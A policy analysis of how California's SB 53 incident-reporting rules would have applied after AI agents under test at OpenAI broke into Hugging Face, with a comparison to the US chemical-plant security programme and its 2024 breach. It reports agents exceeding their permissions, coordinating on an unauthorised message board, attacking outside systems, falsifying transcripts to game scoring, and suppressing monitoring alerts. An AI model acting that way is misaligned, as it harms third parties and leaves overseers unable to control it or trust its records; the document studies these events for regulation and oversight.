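The state laws protect the public only if officials learn of dangerous work inside companies. SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, so the private summaries should cover this kind of internal risk. Yet SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to tell the state anything until more than two months after the public learned of the attack.

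### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Instead, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

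The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or its products.

On July 19, agents in separate tests took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. This triggered an alert, which led OpenAI to discover its connection to the Hugging Face attack.

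| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and decide not to stop it |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and shuts the service down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
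| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the intrusion to its agents and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board.

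### Was it a "critical safety incident"?

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Both deadlines apply only if the event meets one of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

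| Definition | What happened in July | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No reported injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no reported deaths and no sign of $1 billion in damage | Probably not |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | A clear loss of control, but no reported injury | No |
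| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | Agents falsified some records of what they had done | Arguably |

The more natural reading of the second definition requires harm on a very large scale, because the law uses the term "catastrophic risk" only for such harm. A state lawyer could still claim that the risk had come about, even though the harm was small, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the law lists as possible sources of catastrophe.

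The fourth definition is the most promising. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify their transcripts, the records of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small-scale falsifications. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI could argue that the agents were cheating on a test, not deceiving the people who oversee them. The state could reply that investigators rely on the same transcripts, as METR did, so falsifying them also undermines monitoring. The state seems to have the better argument.

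The exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, even though the agents were taking a test at the time. ExploitGym measures hacking ability, and OpenAI did not use it to test whether agents would deceive the company.

It is harder to decide whether the deception showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. OpenAI argues in its report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. But those safeguards were not running in the tests, and hundreds of agents had just worked together to gain deep access to another company's systems. A cautious company would have reported the incident, though one that did not could still defend its decision in court.

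A later discovery might fit the fourth definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If agents used deception to do this in their ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply.

### When the state would have heard

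If the July attack met the fourth definition and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the company had until August 4 to report it, two weeks after it told the public. OpenAI might say that it learned about the falsified transcripts only from METR's investigation. METR's team first arrived on July 29, so the deadline would then have been August 13 at the earliest.

If the attack met none of the definitions, the internal-use summary was the only submission in which SB 53 might have required OpenAI to tell the state about it. On the default schedule, the first summary after the attack was due around September 30, which was 79 days after the attack ended and 71 days after the public announcement. OpenAI could have chosen a different schedule.

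Even then, the summary might not have mentioned the attack, because it only has to cover assessments, not incidents. OpenAI could also have argued that testing a model is different from using it, though that argument would be fairly weak because a small number of its staff were using the unreleased model for research. The investigation after the attack very probably included some assessment of the danger, but the company would have decided how much of it to describe.

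The summary due around June 30, even if candid, would probably not have warned the state before the attack. By then, OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and three days earlier they had traced an alert to ExploitGym. But the company's leaders did not yet understand what was happening.

Outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed an incident report. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and that Cal OES's annual reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. OpenAI's account of its initial response describes its contacts with outside experts, Hugging Face and a software supplier, but does not mention Cal OES. The account deals mainly with technical matters, so the omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI did not file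 a report.

### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, around the day a quarterly summary would have been due. On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco. Bonta said OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

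Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names two legal grounds for the suit, California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, so the suit does not appear to rest mainly on SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and the state can prove one by showing a breach of another law. The news accounts do not show whether Bonta makes that argument.

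The older laws he chose have two advantages over SB 53. They let a court order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, while SB 53 provides only for penalties, and they avoid the dispute over whether the attack was a critical safety incident. But their penalties are much smaller, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It would take 400 violations by one defendant to reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

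According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the public about only 27 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, while it admitted more than 80 to investigators. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but under SB 53 even a serious one would not count as a critical safety incident for loss of control unless someone died or was injured. The state learned the total through an investigation because the law's reporting rules did not require OpenAI to provide it.

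OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. His complaint about fairness is reasonable, and a heavy penalty for the company that disclosed the most could discourage others from disclosing. But if every laboratory has the problem, the state has more reason to require reports from all of them.

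### New laws and new recommendations

OpenAI called for a stricter law on August 22, a month after it announced the attack. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's view that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". In September, Governor Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order asked experts to consider a shutoff and independent audits, but did not require companies to build a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

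California has enacted two laws on independent assessment of AI, and the order told state agencies to speed up work on both. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. As the Governor of California describes them, neither law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

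The Governor's proposals of November 18 go much further, but they are recommendations with no legal force. The state's Government Operations Agency set them out in the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. The table draws on the Governor's summary and on Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

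| Subject | SB 53 | November recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a critical incident | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours, as part of wider incident reporting |
| Safety standards | Large developers write their own frameworks | The state sets minimum standards for all AI companies |
| Independent testing | Not required | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Use of AI to develop AI | No specific figures required | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state can limit it |
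| Dangerous models | Penalties after a breach | The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Whistleblower protection | Certain employees | Contractors and former employees too |

The shorter deadline alone would not have prevented the July attack. If the 48 hours ran from July 20, OpenAI would have had to report by July 22, a day after its public announcement and nine days after the attack ended.

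A wider definition of an incident would have made more difference. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its internal services. If the law had required this to be reported within 48 hours, Cal OES would have known by July 7, the day before the agents reached the internet again. Officials might not have understood the warning or acted in time, but they could have asked whether it was safe to resume the tests. The effect of the recommendation depends on whether legislators include events that have not yet harmed anyone. Singer and colleagues also urge California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

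Independent testing could also improve the private summaries. An outside auditor who worked with a model during development could compare the company's account with its test records while the model was still in internal use, which Cal OES has no power to do. If the law required auditors to tell the state, they could also report tests that the company had left out.

### Shutdowns and limits on self-improvement

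The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. OpenAI did not refuse in July. It stopped the ExploitGym tests soon after the alert and by July 25 had ended all training and use of the main model involved. The agents did their damage before OpenAI knew what they were doing, so a state order would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

Another recommendation, which fits the facts better, would require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. By July 23, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of models involved, but they later found one more version and stopped it on July 29. A practice shutdown might have revealed that the company did not have a complete list.

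A shutdown order could also harm businesses and public services if the state misjudged a danger and switched off a widely used model they depended on. A law could limit this harm by letting a company challenge an order in court within days and by requiring officials to stop only the affected version when that is enough. Stopping a model in internal use would usually harm the public less because it has no outside customers.

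To enforce a limit on recursive self-improvement, the state would need to know how much of a company's research is already done by AI. Disclosing the computing power used for "automating AI development" would help, although a company could define the phrase narrowly and report a small number. Rivals could also learn from the figures, so it would be sensible to submit the details confidentially and publish a rougher total.

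A limit based on computing power alone could restrict the wrong work, because a model might make a large advance with a small experiment while a routine automated search uses far more computing power and discovers little. Officials would also need evidence of what the AI had achieved and how closely people had reviewed its work.

### Who would check, and who would pay?

METR's investigation is a useful example of outside verification because it found more than an official could have found by reading a summary. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

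The work also had serious limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation, and METR did not examine the earlier incidents, the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

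The investigators used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, about two-thirds of the $618,000 a year that the Governor's budget proposed for Cal OES to carry out SB 53. If the state wanted a similar investigation of even a few incidents a year, it would need far more money or have to charge the companies. The November report recommends a surcharge on auditors' fees, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service.

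Auditors also have reasons to avoid harsh criticism. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. METR's report on the July attack says that some drafting and redaction decisions were affected by the knowledge that a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, though METR stands by its conclusions.

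The November report therefore recommends that California license auditors and be able to revoke the licences of those who lose their independence or lack technical skill. It also suggests considering whether state officials, instead of companies, should assign auditors to evaluations. Auditors would then have less reason to please a particular developer, but the developer might cooperate only as far as the law required, whereas OpenAI went beyond its original agreement with METR. Legislators could reduce that problem by giving auditors a clear right of access to transcripts, staff and test systems.

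### The case for and against a stricter law

Safety advocates were arguing for outside verification before the July attack. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, quotes the California Report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and its call for independent verification. The attack strengthens this case, because OpenAI's leaders had misunderstood the warning signs in their own systems and could not have disclosed what they did not know. An outside tester might have recognised the danger earlier, but there is no way to be sure, and METR arrived only after the attack.

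Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports support for the proposals from safety advocates. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. That statement does not amount to an endorsement of all the proposals, which include shutdown orders and limits on AI research.

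Industry groups complained in 2025 that SB 53's quarterly summaries were unnecessary and could attract thieves. The November proposals would strengthen both objections, because the state would hold more reports, some describing weaknesses that companies had only just found. California could address the risk of theft by receiving the most dangerous technical details through a separate secure channel and keeping them only as long as necessary.

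A 48-hour deadline may also require a company to report an incident before it knows which model was responsible or who was harmed. OpenAI needed more than a month to publish its full account of the July attack. The best solution is probably a short first notice followed by updates, with no penalty for an honest early mistake. Legislators could clarify that SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements covers first notices.

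Newsom has urged Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised early legislation on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Legislators could begin proposing bills on December 7. That day, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. If the extension included a duty to report incidents during development, it could cover models never meant for release, like the OpenAI model behind most of the July attack.

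## Chemical plants: an older programme of secret risk submissions, and its breach

The AI reporting systems are too new to show how confidential submissions fare over many years, but an American programme for chemical plants ran from 2007 to 2023. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required plants to tell the Department of Homeland Security which dangerous chemicals they held and how an attacker might get at them. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the programme in its later years. Six months after the programme's legal authority expired, an intruder broke into the system that held the submissions.

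### From a survey to an inspection

The department listed 322 "chemicals of interest" and set a reporting threshold for each. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane, which is flammable, but 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could turn into a weapon. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the steps that followed.

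| Document | What the plant sent | What the department did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Top-Screen | Its location, chemicals and quantities | Dropped about 80 percent of plants and provisionally placed the rest in one of four risk tiers |
| Security vulnerability assessment | Its critical assets and the weaknesses in their protection | Confirmed or changed the tier |
| Site security plan | Existing and planned measures to meet 18 standards, on subjects such as fences, access control and cybersecurity | Reviewed the plan, visited the plant, then approved the plan or sent it back |

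The department assigned plants to tiers by considering whether an attacker could release a chemical on the site, steal it, or sabotage a shipment so that it gave off toxic gas elsewhere. By 2015, about 37,000 plants had sent a Top-Screen and about 2,900 counted as high-risk. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, puts the number of high-risk plants in 2023 at about 3,200, or 7 percent of the country's roughly 45,000 plants with hazardous chemicals.

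The computing threshold in the state AI laws works like the chemical thresholds, but those laws have no second step that sorts developers by risk. A developer whose models turn out to be harmless has the same reporting duty as one whose models can break into company networks.

### Who could read a submission

The assessments, the plans and the department's letters about them belonged to a secrecy category called Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024), a federal employee could see a document only if their official duties required it. State officials and contractors could generally see one only if they needed it for chemical-security work that the department had approved or directed. The department could also require a background check or a non-disclosure agreement.

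To become an authorised user, a person had to complete *Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) Authorized User Training* and file an application. Users had to mark every page of a paper record, lock it away when not in use, and destroy it when they no longer needed it. Anyone who learned of a leak had to tell the department promptly. A person who disclosed a document without permission risked a civil penalty, and a federal employee also risked discipline at work. CISA could also revoke the person's authorised status. California's rule for AI summaries, by comparison, leaves Cal OES to decide what "need to know" means.

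Federal law also gave documents two protections that the state AI laws lack. Under the U.S. Code (2023), the department could share documents with cleared state and local officials, and no state or local law could then force their release. New York cannot give the same protection to an AI summary that it sends to Ohio. The chemical rule also kept protected documents out of unrelated litigation unless the Secretary of Homeland Security allowed access, whereas SB 53 creates no privilege against disclosure in a lawsuit.

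Despite the secrecy, the department had to tell congressional committees every six months how many high-risk plants there were, how many it had inspected and how long it took to review a plan. It also had to give emergency services the information they needed to respond to an attack on a plant. SB 53 requires neither kind of disclosure about the internal-use summaries.

### Orders, fines and closures

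If a plant broke the rules, the department had 14 days to explain the failing in writing. It then ordered the plant to correct the failing, allowing at most 180 days. A plant that still did not comply faced a fine, an order to stop operating, or both. In 2015 the fine could reach $25,000 a day. Knowingly submitting false information could also lead to a fine.

In an emergency, the department could act much faster. The U.S. Code's *Civil enforcement* (2017) section let it order a plant to reduce or stop work without a hearing if there was an imminent threat of death, serious illness or severe injury. The owner then had 20 days to ask for a review. If the review took more than 30 days, the order lapsed unless the department found in writing that the threat continued. California's legislators could use this procedure for the emergency shutdown power the November report recommends.

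As of 2015, officials had preferred to work with plants that fell behind on their security plans rather than take enforcement action. Companies told GAO in its latest audit that they had been able to discuss weaknesses candidly with their CISA contacts without fear of sanctions. This is some evidence against the idea that companies will be frank only with an office that cannot punish them, but GAO interviewed just six companies and a few industry bodies, after the programme had ended.

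### What the auditors found

Plants with toxic chemicals had to report a "distance of concern", the radius within which a toxic cloud could seriously injure or kill people. The department used it to estimate deaths, but verified it only for plants it had already classed as high-risk. GAO recalculated the distance for a sample of plants and estimated that at least 2,700 plants, or 44 percent of those with such chemicals, had reported it wrongly. Those figures were the low end of its range, and its central estimates were 4,173 plants out of 7,749, or 54 percent.

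One plant with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported a distance of 0.9 miles. The correct figure was at least 2.4 miles, which makes the area in danger about seven times as large. Some plants may have followed the wrong instructions. They used the same online tool to report accident risks to the Environmental Protection Agency, whose rules let them take account of dikes and drains. The security programme did not allow this, because it assumed a deliberate attack. Many plants also overstated the distance, which suggests carelessness more than concealment.

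Most of the errors probably did not change a plant's classification, because the distance was only one factor. The department found that it might have misclassified one plant in GAO's sample. Scaled up to all plants, that result suggests about 85 such cases, though the true number could have been as high as 543.

Some plants had sent nothing. In 2013 the department compared its records with the Environmental Protection Agency's and wrote to about 3,300 plants that seemed to be missing. Of these, 1,056 had to file a Top-Screen, but only 24 turned out to be high-risk.

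The delays were worse than the errors. In April 2013, about 3,120 security plans were waiting for review and officials were approving 30 to 40 a month. GAO expected the work to take seven to nine years at that pace. By April 2015, officials were approving 80 to 100 a month, and the remaining 929 plans would take nine to 12 months. Officials had brought inspectors into the reviews, replaced their case-tracking software and let companies with several plants reuse documents.

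Inspections to check whether plants had carried out their approved plans began only in September 2013, six years into the programme. Of the first 69 plants with completed inspection reports, 34 had missed at least one deadline for a promised measure. The department had no written procedure for such cases, and GAO found that it gave some plants more extra time than others.

In 2018, GAO reported that the department still did not measure how much its inspections reduced plants' vulnerability. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that the programme had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for plants in more than ten years.

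### The January 2024 intrusion

When the programme lapsed in July 2023, CISA blocked companies from using the submission system but kept it running. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA took the system fully offline only after discovering the intrusion.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 11 | CISA applies temporary fixes for flaws in its remote-access equipment, made by the company Ivanti |
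| January 19 | CISA orders other federal agencies to protect themselves against the same flaws |
| January 23 | The intrusion begins |
| January 26 | CISA identifies the intrusion and disconnects the system |
| January 31 | Ivanti releases a full security patch |
| March 29 | The department notifies Congress of a "major incident" |
| June 20 | CISA writes to the companies and individuals who may be affected |

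CISA had therefore known about the flaws and taken precautions, but its executive director told CyberScoop that the hackers got around both the temporary fixes and Ivanti's tool for detecting a compromise (*Ivanti-linked breach of CISA potentially affected more than 100,000 individuals*).

The system held Top-Screens, vulnerability assessments, site security plans and user accounts, some dating back to 2007. It also held personal data on 506,191 people whom the programme had checked for terrorist ties. CISA (2024) confirmed in its letter to the plants that the intruder had installed a webshell, a program for running commands remotely, and had used it several times over two days. The investigators found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the Ivanti device or copied any data.

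That did not prove the data was safe. An April notice to Congress, which Grassley (2025) attached to a letter to CISA, described the system as "antiquated". CISA had limited visibility into it and so could not "disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". CISA had encrypted the data, but copies of the keys were stored in the same environment. It believed the system's design had hidden them from the intruder. The June letter mentioned the hidden keys but not the copies or the limited visibility.

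The notice did not identify the intruder but said the methods were consistent with state-sponsored hacking. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a CISA official told companies in July, "We hope that our security measures worked". In March 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley was still asking for the results of the technical investigation.

CISA's letters are dated 146 days after it discovered the intrusion. CISA could not write directly to most of the people it had vetted, because it had never collected their addresses. It asked the plants to notify them or supply their contact details, but had no power to require either, so it also posted a public notice online.

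### After the programme lapsed

The House of Representatives voted to renew the programme on July 25, 2023, two days before its authority ended. Senator Rand Paul blocked the renewal, citing a lack of review of the programme's cost and effectiveness, according to Florida Politics (2024). The audits partly supported him, since the department had not measured how much safer its inspections made plants. A chemical industry group still wanted to keep the rules. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reports that the agency cancelled upcoming inspections and that about 100 inspectors could no longer process plants' reports.

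Congress had still not revived the programme when GAO reported in September 2026. Plants now decide for themselves how much security they need, and CISA offers only voluntary help. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later. GAO also wanted to analyse the programme's old inspection and enforcement data, but CISA no longer kept it in a form that auditors could readily use, so the country has lost much of what it could have learned from nearly ten years of compliance inspections.

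The lapse also left the secrecy of old submissions in doubt. Congress had put the freedom-of-information exemption in the same temporary law as the rest of the programme, so a journalist could argue that the exemption had expired too. The department could still invoke general exemptions, but a permanent secrecy rule would have been simpler. A federal law that overrode the state AI laws could raise the same doubt about summaries submitted under them.

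### Which lessons apply to AI

An AI authority should ask for the figures behind a conclusion. GAO could find the wrong distances because plants had also reported their chemicals and quantities. If the plants had sent only the distance, or only the word "low", nobody could have corrected the error from the file.

An AI assessment is harder to check than a chemical plant's, even when officials have the figures. Two people who enter the same chemical, quantity and terrain into the online tool should get the same distance, whereas no accepted formula converts a model's success in simulated break-ins into a probability of catastrophe. Officials could check whether an AI company's figures were consistent, but they would have to judge for themselves what the figures meant.

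Inspectors also found failings that they might have missed from paperwork alone. An inspector can see that a fence is incomplete or that nobody is watching an alarm. A walk through an AI developer's office would reveal much less, so an equivalent inspection would need access to the company's models, logs and test transcripts. The EU's AI Office can demand such access, but Cal OES cannot.

The chemical programme's pace would be too slow for AI. CISA aimed to inspect high-risk plants every two years, and plants commonly had six to 12 months to make a promised improvement. That can work for a storage tank that will stand in the same place for decades, but by the end of a year-long review, an AI company might have already replaced the model. The states should at least find it easier to avoid a backlog, because they will receive summaries from a small number of developers instead of surveys from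 thousands of plants.

However, a theft of chemical records does more harm because plants change slowly. A site plan from 2010 could still help an attacker in 2024 if the plant had kept the same layout. Most test results for a retired AI model would lose their usefulness sooner, but a description of how a company vets its staff, or of a weakness that several of its models share, could stay useful for years.

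Deleting old files would limit that danger, but a rule requiring deletion may not be enough. The chemical programme had such a rule, subject to federal record-keeping law, yet the intruder may have had access to submissions from the programme's first year. Article 78 similarly requires EU authorities to delete data they no longer need.

The breach suggests specific ways for Cal OES to meet its general duty to take precautions. It should store encryption keys separately from the summaries, take unused files offline, and keep access logs that show what an intruder opened. It should also have a current security contact at each developer and a deadline for warning them. A developer that learned within a day that its summary might have leaked could change its access controls or fix a weakness the summary described, whereas after 146 days an attacker might already have exploited that weakness.
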